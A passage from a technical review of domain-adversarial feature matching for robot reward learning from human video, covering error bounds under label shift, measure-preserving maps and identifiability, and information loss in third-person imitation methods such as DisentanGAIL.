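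With the stages scored 0, 0.5 and 1, turning the robot's progress distribution into the person's means moving 40 percent of the frames from reaching to carrying and 10 percent from carrying to placed. Each move covers a distance of 0.5, so the average over all frames is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The predictor's mean absolute errors on the person and the robot must therefore add up to at least 0.25. If the predictor is perfect on the person, its scores for the robot are off by at least 0.25 on average. The order-preserving case reaches this minimum, with an average predicted progress of 0.5 for the robot, twice the true average of 0.25.

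Zhao also shows that the errors add up to at least the difference between the two averages, a simpler bound that again gives 0.25 in the cup example. But equal averages don't rule out forced errors. If one body spent half its time at 0 and half at 1, and another spent all its time at 0.5, both would average 0.5, but the Wasserstein-1 distance between them would be 0.5.

When the original frames fully determine progress but the two bodies' predictions match only approximately, the minimum sum of their mean absolute errors falls by the distance between the two distributions of predictions. Matching features under a Wasserstein distance limits that distance only if small changes in the features cause small changes in the predictions. For example, suppose the feature distributions are 0.05 apart and the predictions change by at most 2 per unit of feature distance. The distributions of predictions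 are then at most 0.10 apart, and the mean absolute errors still add up to at least 0.15.

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower bound on squared error. If features reveal nothing about the domain, the mean squared error is at least the variance of the target multiplied by the squared correlation between target and domain. This product is the part of the variance that knowing the domain would explain. In the cup example, if half the frames come from each body, the body explains about 13 percent of the variance in progress, so the mean squared error is at least 0.016 and the typical error is at least 0.125.

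This bound uses only the difference between averages. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) measures the error that matching forces by the squared Wasserstein distance from each group's distribution to a single compromise distribution between them. For the cup, this gives a mean squared error of at least 0.031, or a typical error of about 0.18.

### Do real bodies differ in this way?

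The percentages in the cup example are invented, but Zakka and colleagues provide some evidence that such differences occur in practice. In their simulated sweeping task, an agent pushes three blocks into a target zone. They collected 1,000 successful demonstrations from each of four bodies.

| Body | Average length of a demonstration, in steps | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 48.0 | 28.5 |
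| Medium stick | 59.9 | 27.9 |
| Short stick | 81.7 | 35.0 |
| Gripper | 110.8 | 39.8 |

They also mapped how often each agent visited each part of the workspace. The long stick covered less of it than the gripper did. Unlike the long stick, the short stick and the gripper often have to move the blocks one at a time.

Real videos vary at least as much. In another of their data sets, people moved five pens into one cup and then into a second, using their hands or various tools. They took 10.8 seconds on average with all five fingers of a bare hand, and 38.1 seconds with a pair of quick-grip clamps.

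Duration alone doesn't prove that the progress distributions differ. If the gripper were slower by the same factor at every stage, its videos would be longer, but the share of frames at each stage would stay the same. The visitation maps add evidence that the bodies take different routes, but they don't show how much of the task was complete at each position.

The simulator tracks how many blocks are in the zone, so engineers could directly measure how differently the bodies spend their time. They could compute the share of each body's frames with zero, one, two and three blocks delivered, then take the total variation distance between bodies. The bodies' strategies give reason to expect a large distance. Suppose, for illustration, that the long stick has no blocks delivered in 90 percent of its frames and all three in the other 10 percent. If the gripper spends 30 percent of its frames at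 each of zero, one and two blocks and 10 percent at three, the distance is 0.6. A finer score might give a different figure, because counting delivered blocks ignores how close the remaining blocks are to the zone.

### Failures and beginners

Even two identical bodies can have different progress distributions if one of them is still learning. Zakka and colleagues discarded unsuccessful demonstrations, so every video in their simulated training set ends with the task complete, but their learning agent began by collecting 5,000 observations while acting at random. They trained the encoder before this practice began, using the timing of events instead of a domain discriminator, so its training did not include the random frames. A method that matches features during practice would include such frames in the comparison.

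Suppose an untrained robot spends 98 percent of its frames reaching and 2 percent carrying, and never places the cup. Its progress distribution is 0.78 away from the person's, so perfect matching forces a joint error of at least 0.78. If the predictor is right about every frame of the person, it must also label 20 percent of the robot's frames "placed", which gives the robot credit for finishing a task it never finished.

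Failed attempts also change how much time a robot spends at each stage. A robot that keeps dropping the cup keeps returning to the reaching stage, while successful demonstrations contain few such returns. This difference changes during training, because the robot spends more of its time at later stages as it improves. Recording failures in the source domain, as Stadie and colleagues did for a different purpose, may reduce the difference.

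### Evidence from trained networks

Experiments on fairness show that the amount of error matching adds varies. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on US census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0 percent of the men and 11.3 percent of the women did. Without an adversary, the two groups' error rates added up to 0.275. With the heaviest adversarial weight, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions fell from 0.189 to 0.028, and the sum of their error rates rose to 0.360.

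The rise is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is a weak test of the bound. With a prediction gap of 0.028, the theory requires a joint error of only 0.169, well below the network's joint error even without an adversary. Income is hard to predict from census records, so most of the error had other causes.

In a regression task on law school data, Zhao found almost no loss of accuracy from matching. Increasing the penalty on the Wasserstein distance reduced the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions of predictions from 0.296 to 0.048. The sum of the groups' errors was 0.069 both without the penalty and at its highest setting, and 0.059 at an intermediate one. Zhao suggests that the method's limit on the size of the network's weights may have improved accuracy. A lower bound on error has little practical effect when the distributions of true values are close or when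 the predictor's errors already exceed the bound for other reasons.

Zhao and colleagues' 2019 experiments are closer to transferring a reward, because they used unlabelled target data. They applied the adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues to MNIST, USPS and SVHN, three collections of digit images in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. In four transfers between collections, accuracy on the target rose rapidly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

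They then made the proportions more unequal. In one test, they removed 70 percent of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and transferred to the full USPS collection. In another, they kept only zeros and ones in both collections and removed 70 percent of the zeros from MNIST. The effect followed the same pattern as in the original experiments but was stronger.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The main tests used small networks to classify digits in greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels, so they provide no direct evidence about progress or about policies trained on a reward. All the transfers involved some label shift, so we can't tell whether accuracy would also have declined without it. However, the effect was stronger when the proportions were more unequal, which suggests that label shift was a cause. Tachet des Combes and colleagues later found further evidence for this: reweighting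 the source classes to correct their proportions helped most when the mismatch was large.

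## Can perfectly matched features still pair the wrong states?

Engineers can remove label shift by retiming or reweighting the videos until both bodies have the same progress distribution. The lower bound on the joint error then falls to zero, but the joint error itself may stay high. Matching controls how many frames get each feature value but not which frames get it, so a robot that has barely started can end up with the features of a person who has nearly finished.

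### A shift that makes two domains identical

Zhao and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional example of this, in which each frame is a number x. We can think of x as the position of a cup on a long table, with a shelf between 0 and 1. The person carries the cup from −1 to 0, and the robot carries it from 2 to 1. Both move at constant speed, so the person's positions are uniform on (−1, 0) and the robot's on (1, 2).

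The predictor must classify whether the cup has moved more than halfway. For the person, the correct answer is yes when x is above −1/2, and for the robot, when x is below 3/2. A predictor that outputs yes only when x is between −1/2 and 3/2 classifies every frame correctly, so the joint error of the best predictor, λ\*, is zero before any matching.

Now let the encoder add 1 to the person's positions and subtract 1 from the robot's. Both sets of features become uniform on (0, 1), and no discriminator can do better than chance. But the person nears the shelf as Z rises, while the robot nears it as Z falls. At Z = 0.9, the person has covered nine tenths of the distance and the robot only one tenth. For any Z above 1/2, the correct answer is yes for the person and no for the robot, and below 1/2 it is the other way round. Whatever a predictor answers, it is right about one body and wrong about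 the other, so for every predictor

ε_S + ε_T = 1

After matching, a predictor that is correct on every frame of the person is wrong on every frame of the robot. Matching has raised λ\* from 0 to 1, so the upper bound still holds but guarantees only that the target error is at most 100 percent. The lower bound is zero throughout, because the answer is yes in half of each domain's frames.

Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound without λ\*. Its third term is the share of frames on which the two domains' correct labelling rules disagree. Here the rules disagree on every frame after the shift, so that term is 1. Like λ\*, it can't be computed without labels from the target.

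A better encoder exists. It could reflect the robot's positions instead of shifting them, so that Z = 2 − x for the robot and x + 1 for the person. During training, engineers could not tell the two encoders apart:

| | Robot's positions shifted | Robot's positions reflected |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between feature distributions | 0 | 0 |
| Error of the best predictor on the person's frames | 0 | 0 |
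| Error of that predictor on the robot's frames | 100% | 0 |

Adversarial training uses only the quantities in the first two rows.

### Pairing starts with finishes

The same example works when progress is continuous. If progress p is uniform on 0 to 1 for both bodies, then 1 − p is uniform too. An encoder can therefore set Z = p for the person and Z = 1 − p for the robot and still match the distributions perfectly, even though the robot's first frame then has the same features as the person's last frame.

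Source labels can't reveal the reversal, because the task loss depends only on the person's frames, which the reversal doesn't change. Sharing one encoder between the bodies doesn't prevent the reversal either. The encoder's input shows a hand in one domain and a gripper in the other, so it can compute a different function for each.

A predictor that is perfect on the person would then be off by 0.5 on average for the robot, compared with 0.25 for answering 0.5 on every frame. If the robot received the score as its reward at every step, it would earn the most by leaving the cup where it started. If the reward were the change in score, the robot would be rewarded for carrying the cup away from the shelf.

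Less drastic errors are also possible. Suppose engineers retime the robot's videos in the original cup example to match the person's proportions. The reaching and placed stages then each make up 20 percent of the frames, so an encoder can swap them for the robot without changing the overall distribution. The swap is plausible because both stages show an empty hand or gripper. The predictor would be wrong on 40 percent of the robot's frames and give full reward before the gripper had touched the cup.

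### Measure-preserving maps

Reversals and swaps are both measure-preserving maps, which rearrange points but leave the overall distribution unchanged. If a map correctly turns robot frames into person frames, applying a measure-preserving map afterwards gives a different map whose output has exactly the same distribution. Distribution matching therefore can't recover the correspondence between the two domains.

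*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) examines what measure-preserving maps imply for CycleGAN, a method that learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. CycleGAN trains one translator in each direction and matches the distribution of its output to the other collection. A further penalty, the cycle loss, requires that translating an image there and back returns the original. The paper proves that this penalty does not rule out measure-preserving maps either. If the first translator swaps the twos and the sixes, the second can swap them back and recover the original images. The paper also proves that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one measure-preserving map, so CycleGAN has as many perfect solutions as the data has measure-preserving maps.

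Many different maps can usually rearrange the points of a distribution while leaving the distribution unchanged. Moriakov and colleagues point out that, for a uniform distribution on an interval, swapping any two non-overlapping pieces of equal length does this. Most of these maps have sudden jumps, which might be hard for a neural network to learn, but smooth ones are common too. For example, rotating a round Gaussian cloud about its center leaves its distribution unchanged. In *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, Shrestha and Fu (2024) proved that any distribution with a continuous, positive density on a region without holes has at least one such continuous map besides the one that leaves every point in place.

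*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in one dimension, the only smooth maps that preserve a uniform distribution on 0 to 1 are the identity, which leaves every point in place, and the reversal, which sends u to 1 − u. A slope steeper than 1 would spread the points out and a gentler slope would crowd them together, so the slope must be 1 or −1 everywhere. Other continuous distributions also have one reversal each, which swaps the lowest tenth of the points with the highest tenth, and so on towards the middle. A smooth encoder that keeps all the information about progress and nothing else would therefore pair the two bodies' states either correctly or exactly backwards.

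Networks do learn maps that match the distributions but pair the wrong items. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate the MNIST digits into themselves. The network learned to permute the digits, for example by turning twos into sixes and sixes into twos, instead of learning the obvious solution of leaving every image unchanged. In a second experiment, they translated between two kinds of MRI brain scan and mirrored the output from left to right, so that it no longer matched the individual patient. Mirroring raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, but it lowered the signal-to-noise ratio against the true scan from 23.8 to 15.4.

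CycleGAN often works anyway, and Moriakov and colleagues suspect that network architecture strongly influences which solution training finds. Architecture may also help an encoder for robot video. If the same cup and shelf appear in both domains, treating them alike is probably easier for the network to learn than reversing them for one body, although the matching objective does not favor either solution.

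Information about the order of frames, which marginal matching of single frames ignores, would help more. In the reversed pairing, the features rise over a person's video and fall over a robot's, so a discriminator that received short sequences of frames could detect the difference. Methods based on cycle-consistency over time also use order.

### Matching several distributions with one map

An objective identifies a map if that map is its only best solution. *Multi-domain image generation and translation with identifiability guarantees* notes that infinitely many joint distributions can share the same marginals, and it addresses this by requiring the domains to differ as little as possible. Shrestha and Fu instead matched several distributions at once.

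Suppose both bodies have recordings of the whole task, with progress uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and clips concentrated on the later part, with an average progress of 2/3. Reversing progress leaves the distribution of the full recordings unchanged but changes the clips' average to 1/3. A single smooth map that matches both sets must therefore leave progress unchanged.

In the general method, each image carries a label u, such as hair colour, that translation should not change. All labels share one translator, but each value of u has its own discriminator, which compares translated images with real ones that have the same label. By the theorem, the method recovers the true map if that map is continuous and invertible and the distributions are "sufficiently diverse", meaning that for any two separate connected regions, at least one value of u gives them different probabilities. If each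 pair of distributions fails this diversity test with probability at most ρ, the method succeeds with probability at least 1 − ρ^n, where n is the number of pairs. With ρ = 0.3, this lower bound is 0.7 for two labels and above 0.999 for four labels, which form six pairs. The formula treats the pairs as independent, which is optimistic when they share distributions.

The diversity condition is easy to meet in one dimension but gets harder as dimensions are added. If a plane contains two round clouds of points, reflecting it across the line through their centres leaves both distributions unchanged. In D dimensions, D or fewer round clouds of equal density always share such a reflection, so 100-dimensional features would need more than 100 clouds to rule it out.

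An experiment in *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) seems to show the effect. The method replaces the discriminators with flow matching, which learns a velocity that moves each point gradually from source to target. Straight paths from different groups can cross, which deflects points into the wrong group, so the method first learns curved paths that avoid each other. In a three-dimensional test with two round clouds, where the true map sent each point x to −x, the average error was 10.1 with straight paths and 3.2 with curved ones.

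The method appears to have matched the clouds correctly but reversed the points inside them, which would explain the remaining error of 3.2. Points in such a cloud lie about 1.6 from its centre on average, so reflecting every point through the centre would produce an average error of twice that, or 3.2.

For a robot, the equivalent would be matching reaching with reaching and carrying with carrying, but running progress backwards within each stage. Stages don't overlap, so matching one doesn't constrain the order of frames in another. Shrestha and Fu proved that when the regions that fail the diversity test have a diameter of at most r, the error is at most 2rL, where L measures how much the true map can stretch distances. Finer labels make these regions smaller, which lowers the bound.

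### One known pair

Labelling every frame takes a lot of work, but Shrestha and colleagues found conditions under which a single matched pair is enough. For example, a reversal of progress maps u to 1 − u. These are equal only at u = 1/2, so one robot frame with a known counterpart rules out the reversal unless the frame is at the exact midpoint.

Frames have many dimensions, so the full theorem needs more assumptions. The true map has to be smooth and invertible, and the pair has to be exact. The map must also be sparse, in the sense that each input coordinate affects few output coordinates. More precisely, for every input there must be a set of outputs that have only that input in common. A technical condition excludes degenerate data. Among all invertible maps that match the distributions and fit the known pair, the method then picks the one with the fewest links between inputs and outputs.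 The proof has three steps:

1. Sparsity leaves only maps that differ from the true one by reordering the coordinates and transforming each of them separately.
2. Matching the distributions allows at most two smooth transformations per coordinate. With D coordinates, at most 2^D · D! candidates remain, or about 3.7 billion when D is 10.
3. Each wrong candidate agrees with the true map only on a set of points with probability zero, so a randomly chosen pair excludes all of them at once.

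In a two-dimensional test, one pair reduced the translation error from 0.83 to 0.17. The distributions already matched well without it. Shrestha and colleagues also translated digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees, and line drawings of shoes into rotated photographs. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

| Method | Extra information | Error on digits | Perceptual distance on shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
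| CycleGAN | None | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Several distributions (2024) | Digit or type of shoe, for every image | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| One or a few known pairs (2026) | 1 pair for digits, 10 for shoes | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The results of the shoe test and a third test, on measurements of single cells, both fit the theory. The shoe test needed ten known pairs because real images satisfy the assumptions only approximately and training doesn't find the exact optimum. In the single-cell test, a known pair helped only in combination with the sparsity penalty.

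### Could video of people and robots meet the assumptions?

None of these experiments used video of people and robots, and such video breaks several of the assumptions.

The most serious problem is invertibility, which requires every robot frame to have exactly one human counterpart and vice versa. A hand has many more joints than a two-fingered gripper, so many hand poses correspond to one gripper pose. Some states have no counterpart. In the five-pen task, for example, a gripper's frames with two pens in the cup match nothing in video of a hand that scoops up all five. Shrestha and Fu acknowledge that their analysis would need major revision for cases with several correct translations.

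The theorems also assume that the true map carries the whole source distribution onto the target distribution. If that map preserves progress, the source and target must have the same distribution of progress. In the original cup example these distributions differ, so no map can both preserve progress and match the source distribution to the target.

Sparsity is most plausible for changes like rotating a digit, where each output pixel depends on a single input pixel. It is doubtful when a gripper replaces a hand, because moving one finger changes many pixels. Exact pairs are also hard to define for bodies of different shapes, and Shrestha and colleagues did not analyse approximate pairs.

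*Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) treats each image as a combination of content, which the domains share, and style, which is specific to each domain. For robot video, the content could be task progress and the style could be the body's appearance. The method matches only the distribution of content, not of whole frames, and requires the learned content and style to be independent. The paper proves that this method recovers the content, in a form consistent across domains, from as few as two domains without paired images. Earlier results of this kind needed 2d + 1 domains, where d is the number of style dimensions.

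The theorem relies on three assumptions that are hard to satisfy here. Content must have the same distribution in every domain, which excludes label shift. Content must also be independent of style, but a gripper's pose depends on the stage of the task. The domains must also vary enough that any set of content-and-style combinations has different probabilities in at least two of them, unless the set is defined by content alone or has probability zero in some domain.

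This last assumption fails if hands and grippers never look alike. For example, the set containing "early progress with a hand" and "late progress with a gripper" is not defined by content alone, but it has a probability of 0.1 in both domains if progress is uniform and early and late mean the first and last tenth. The reversed encoder, which outputs p for hands and 1 − p for grippers, then satisfies every constraint of the method. Its content has the same distribution in both domains and is independent of style.

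A known pair would determine the direction if engineers already had features that contained only progress, but finding such features is the original problem.

### When progress means elapsed time

Elapsed-time labels give every complete demonstration the same spread of progress values from 0 to 1, so there is no label shift and the lower bound on the joint error is zero.

The difference between the bodies hasn't gone away, though. In the original cup example, the same events get different labels:

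| Event | Person's label | Robot's label |
|---|---|---|
| Video starts | 0 | 0 |
| Cup leaves the table | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cup reaches the shelf | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Video ends | 1 | 1 |

An encoder that represents the state of the cup the same way for both bodies gives the grasp the same features in both domains, but the correct label for those features differs between the domains. The label shift has therefore become conditional shift. If each body advances steadily within each stage, a predictor that is perfect on the person's labels is off by 0.20 on average for the robot.

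A different encoder could pair frames by the fraction of time elapsed. Its features would match perfectly, and one predictor could reproduce every label for both bodies, so all three terms of the upper bound, including λ\*, would be zero. But it would pair the same frames as order-preserving matching did under label shift, so half of the robot's frames would again share features with a later stage of the person's task.

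Training would favour this second encoder, because pairing by the state of the cup leaves the feature distributions at least 0.40 apart, and the domain discriminator penalises that gap. Complete robot videos already come with elapsed-time labels. Adding these to the task loss would rule out a full reversal, but it would penalise the correct pairing a second time. Testing against held-out time labels wouldn't expose the mistake, because the encoder that pairs by time would have no error and the one that pairs by state would have an error of 0.20.

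Stage annotations like those in *SARM* would remove the conditional shift in the labels, but the original label shift would return, and perfect matching would again force a joint error of at least 0.40.

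## When does adversarial training erase the evidence of progress?

In imitation learning, the source videos usually show an expert succeeding, while the target videos show a learner that mostly fails. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf, a frame with the cup on the shelf shows progress, but it is also more likely to come from the expert's videos. A domain discriminator can use the cup's position just as it uses the colour of the gripper, so adversarial training pushes the encoder to remove both from its features.

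*EgoBridge* (2025), a method for training policies on human and robot data together, does not rely on matching features alone because doing so can discard information that matters for choosing actions. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) criticises the zero-mutual-information constraint in third-person imitation learning. It gives a small example in which features with no information about the domain can also have no information about the goal.

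### An example with two binary variables

In the example, an agent has to reach a target and stay there. Each observation consists of two binary variables, x and y. The variable x is 1 in the expert's domain and 0 in the learner's, and y is 1 when the agent is at the target and 0 otherwise. A good encoder would discard x and keep y.

Half the frames come from each domain. If a frame shows the agent at the target, the probability that it comes from the expert's domain is 4/5. For all other frames, the probability is 2/7. Six frames from each domain are enough to produce these figures:

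| | At the target | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's frames | 4 | 2 |
| Learner's frames | 1 | 5 |

The proof covers encoders without randomness, which always give the same observation the same features:

1. The features must be independent of the domain, and x is the domain, so the encoder has to ignore x. Its output depends on y alone.
2. Suppose the encoder gives different outputs for y = 0 and y = 1. Then the features reveal y.
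3. But y helps to predict the domain, so the features would too, which breaks the requirement. The encoder must therefore give every frame the same output.

The first step needs a further argument because an encoder can use x and still match the two distributions, as with the reversed pairings in the previous section. If the expert were at the target in 5 of 6 frames and the learner in 1 of 6, an encoder could give the expert's five target frames the same features as the learner's five non-target frames. This cannot happen in the example, where an encoder can split the expert's frames only 4 to 2 and the learner's only 5 to 1. The distributions therefore match only if every frame gets the same features, so the conclusion holds.

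### How much information disappears?

The loss is total because the encoder has only four possible inputs and no randomness. In their 2020 work on the limits of invariant features, Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an encoder can keep if it may also use randomness. When the frames determine both the domain D and a binary label Y, features with no information about D can carry at most

H(Y) − Δ · H(D)

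bits of information about Y. Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and Δ is the difference between the two domains' shares of frames with Y = 1. In the example, H(Y) is 0.98, H(D) is 1 and Δ is 4/6 − 1/6 = 1/2. The features can therefore keep up to 0.48 of the 0.98 bits.

An encoder with three feature values reaches this maximum:

| Feature value | Expert's frames | Learner's frames |
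|---|---|---|
| A | 1 at the target | 1 at the target |
| B | 2 elsewhere | 2 elsewhere |
| C | 3 at the target | 3 elsewhere |

The encoder chooses at random which of the expert's target frames get A and which of the learner's other frames get B. Each value is then as common in the expert's frames as in the learner's. A and B reveal whether the agent is at the target, but C, which covers half of all frames, does not. In real images, irrelevant details such as slight changes in lighting could supply the randomness, so a real encoder need not lose all information about whether the agent is at the target.

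Even this encoder would leave an adversarial imitation learner without a reward signal. If all the expert's frames come from one domain and all the learner's from the other, distinguishing expert from learner is the same classification problem as distinguishing the domains. When the features match exactly, the best classifier that sees one frame at a time outputs 50 percent for every frame, so the reward it supplies is constant. The remaining 0.48 bits could help only a predictor that gets progress labels from another source.

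Matching removes more information about the target as the gap in success, Δ, grows. If the expert were at the target in every frame and the learner in none, Δ would be 1, and no encoder that matched the two feature distributions could keep any information about the target.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated the least domain information that features can carry if they keep everything about Y. This minimum equals the mutual information between Y and the domain, about 0.20 bits in the example. An encoder allowed 0.20 bits of domain information could therefore keep all the evidence about Y, while an encoder allowed none would lose at least half of it.

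### Limits above zero

Cetin and Celiktutan built this kind of allowance into a method called DisentanGAIL. As in third-person imitation learning, the reward depends on how expert a classifier rates the behaviour, here from the features of the last four frames. Training limits the mutual information between features and domain in two sets of data:

- **Demonstrations and the learner's attempts:** less than 1 bit, which they set to 0.99 in practice.
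- **Recordings in which neither agent attempts the task:** close to zero, set to 0.001. Both agents simply act at random.

The demonstration limit is weak. When half the frames come from each domain, the domain label carries only 1 bit. A feature that identified the domain correctly in 99.9 percent of frames would carry about 0.989 bits and would satisfy the limit. Cetin and Celiktutan only aimed to stop the classifier from relying entirely on domain differences, so that it would also have to use evidence of progress.

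The 0.99-bit limit is stricter than it looks because the penalty is proportional to all the domain information, not just the excess over the limit. The penalty's weight grows by half whenever the estimated domain information exceeds 0.99 bits and shrinks by a third whenever the estimate falls below half that. Between those two thresholds, the penalty still pushes domain information down.

Limiting adversarial training to random data removes differences in appearance without using successful attempts. If neither agent is attempting the task, both should make similarly little progress, so any feature that separates their data probably reflects the body, the camera or the scene. The assumption of similar progress may fail for some bodies. For example, a long arm moving at random might touch the target more often than a short one. Random behaviour also rarely gets close to finishing a task, so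 this limit does little to control the features of those late stages.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, 2019) had used a similar idea for imitation within a single domain. They collected frames that contain little or no task behaviour, either from random actions or from the start of each episode. Whenever the classifier could tell the expert's frames in this set from the learner's with at least 50 percent accuracy, they reversed its objective on those frames. When they changed the colour of the expert's gripper in a simulated lifting task, their method still solved the task and outperformed the expert, while a version without the collected frames got worse. They also reported that Stadie and colleagues' method for extracting invariant features did not adequately solve the problem in their setting.

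### Hidden domain information

A limit on mutual information works only if the estimate is accurate. DisentanGAIL estimates mutual information with a separate network, which learns to give high scores to features paired with their true domain labels and low scores to features paired with random labels. The gap between the scores gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so the true value may be higher. If the network stops improving too early, the encoder can pass on domain information in a form that the network doesn't detect, which Cetin and Celiktutan call domain information disguising.

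They use two defences. First, they train two estimators independently and take the higher estimate, so the encoder would have to evade both. Second, they limit how sharply the classifier's output can change with its input, which makes it less able to exploit subtle traces that the estimators missed. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert's performance, removing both defences lowered the average score from 0.860 to 0.763 on a reaching task and from 0.918 to 0.750 on a balancing task when both the body and the appearance differed. Removing only one defence made almost no difference in the reaching task. The standard errors were between 0.08 and 0.23, so these results are only suggestive.

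Researchers have found the same weakness outside robotics. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018), a network learned to classify the sentiment of a text while an adversary tried to predict the author's race from the network's features. Adversarial training removed some of the information about race and kept the adversary's accuracy near chance, but a second classifier trained afterwards could still recover part of that information. Accuracy on sentiment also fell. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports similar leakage from a model that predicts age.

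An encoder can lose information about the task and still produce features from which a new classifier can identify the domain. A discriminator that performs at chance during training is therefore poor evidence that the features match.

### Tests on simulated robots

Cetin and Celiktutan tested DisentanGAIL on six families of simulated tasks. In each, they trained an expert in one version of the environment and recorded videos of it, and a learner in another version had to imitate the videos without access to the true reward. The table shows average scores over five runs when both the body and the appearance differed:

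| Method | Reaching with an arm (Reacher) | Balancing a pole (Inverted Pendulum) | Pushing an object (Pusher) | Striking a ball (Striker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisentanGAIL | 0.860 | 0.918 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| DisentanGAIL without random data | 0.578 | 0.887 | 0.677 | 0.707 |
| Domain confusion instead of the two limits | 0.523 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.554 |
| No regularisation | 0.186 | 0.682 | 0.657 | 0.504 |
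| Original third-person imitation | 0.235 | 0.254 | −0.020 | 0.081 |

The original third-person algorithm did worst on three of the four tasks, but those scores are weak evidence about the confound. When Cetin and Celiktutan added that algorithm's domain confusion penalty to their own system, the Striker score rose from 0.081 to 0.554. So much of the gap must come from other differences between the two systems, such as the reinforcement learning algorithm.

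A comparison of domain confusion and the two limits within the same system is more informative, because both versions used the random recordings. The version with the two limits scored higher on all four tasks. On Striker, domain confusion scored 0.554 (standard error 0.134), hardly better than the 0.504 (standard error 0.069) scored with no regularisation.

The version without random data still had the demonstration limit and scored 0.578 on Reacher, compared with 0.186 for no regularisation. So even a limit just below 1 bit can help. The full method scored 0.860, but the further rise isn't due to the random-data limit alone, because this method also used the random recordings as extra examples of failure.

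### Tightening the limit

If success and domain are confounded, a tighter limit on the demonstrations and the learner's attempts should remove more of the evidence of progress. Cetin and Celiktutan tested five limits on the two simpler tasks. Here are the scores with changes to both body and appearance:

| Limit, in bits | Reacher | Inverted Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.860 | 0.918 |
| 0.75 | 0.897 | 0.772 |
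| 0.50 | 0.837 | 0.790 |
| 0.25 | 0.848 | 0.720 |
| 0.01 | 0.576 | 0.630 |

On Reacher, the score stayed about the same down to a limit of 0.25 bits and then fell sharply. The two-variable example would predict this pattern, because its encoder can keep all the evidence about the target until the limit falls below 0.20 bits. The Inverted Pendulum scores fell earlier and less regularly. Their standard error was 0.345 at the tightest limit, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

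Cetin and Celiktutan also estimated the mutual information between the features and the environment's true reward. The estimates tended to be lower when the limit was tighter. This supports their explanation more directly than the policy's scores do, because mutual information measures what the features contain.

Their results without any change of body or appearance complicate the explanation. The expert's videos still showed more success than the learner's attempts, so success still helped to identify which set a frame came from. Yet tightening the limit from 0.99 to 0.01 bits lowered the Reacher score only from 0.973 to 0.921 and the Inverted Pendulum score only from 1.021 to 0.992, so this confound alone apparently did little damage. The large losses occurred when the encoder also had to remove visible differences, perhaps because the stronger penalty this required removed other information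 too.

### Harder versions of the same tasks

*Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2023) retested both methods as baselines for a new one. Both did well on the easy versions of the tasks but poorly on harder versions, in which the pole had to stay up for 1,000 steps instead of 50 and the arm's target was chosen from 16 positions instead of being fixed. The arm's position is enough to tell expert behaviour from random behaviour when the target is fixed. If the target changes between episodes, the same position can be a success in one episode and a failure in the next, so the features have to represent the arm and the target together.

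Choi and colleagues looked for the cause in the features and in the reward itself:

- When they trained a network to rebuild images from the features of the third-person algorithm, the results were badly broken in a task with a tilted camera. The features had lost information that the task needed.
- In a two-dimensional map of the third-person algorithm's features, random behaviour in the source and random behaviour in the target formed separate groups, so the features also still revealed the domain.
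- In some examples from an arm task, a baseline gave a higher reward when the arm moved away from the target than when it moved towards it.

The evidence that DisentanGAIL's features reveal the domain is weaker. Choi and colleagues report that its features for random behaviour in the target domain were well separated from those for expert behaviour in the source domain. They argue that the two should overlap somewhat, because random actions sometimes look expert. But random and expert behaviour mostly differ, so much of the separation could reflect behaviour rather than domain.

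The paper's own method adds networks that reconstruct images from the features. In a transfer from a three-jointed arm to a two-jointed one, basic adversarial training gave an average return of −10.7, where values closer to zero are better. Adding reconstruction raised the return to −6.0, and the full set of consistency checks raised it to −2.6.

The retest also shows a weakness in how Cetin and Celiktutan reported their results. They reported the best average performance reached so far, which can't fall during training. In Choi and colleagues' harder arm tasks, the baselines improved at first and then slowly got worse, a decline that a best-so-far score would hide.

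None of these experiments used real robots or video of people. The bodies differed by a joint, a colour or the length of a limb, and in Cetin and Celiktutan's camera tests the view tilted by 14.1 degrees. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) adds that the policies in this line of work received the simulator's exact state instead of images. It calls adversarial training unstable and bases its reward on the likelihood that a video prediction model assigns to the learner's frames.

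The scores also measure policies, and a policy can succeed even if its reward measures progress differently in the two domains. Cetin and Celiktutan checked the features more directly by pairing frames with the closest features across the two domains. The pairs appeared to show similar levels of progress, but were less consistent when domain confusion was used. However, Cetin and Celiktutan displayed only a few pairs per task and judged them by eye.

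### How evidence of progress can survive

The proof in the two-variable example applies only when the features carry exactly zero information about the domain. Practical methods penalize this information but never quite eliminate it. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that the domain confusion penalty is a heuristic and not a precise constraint, so their proof doesn't imply that third-person imitation must fail. Third-person imitation did learn three simple tasks, but with a penalty, the outcome depends on the penalty's weight.

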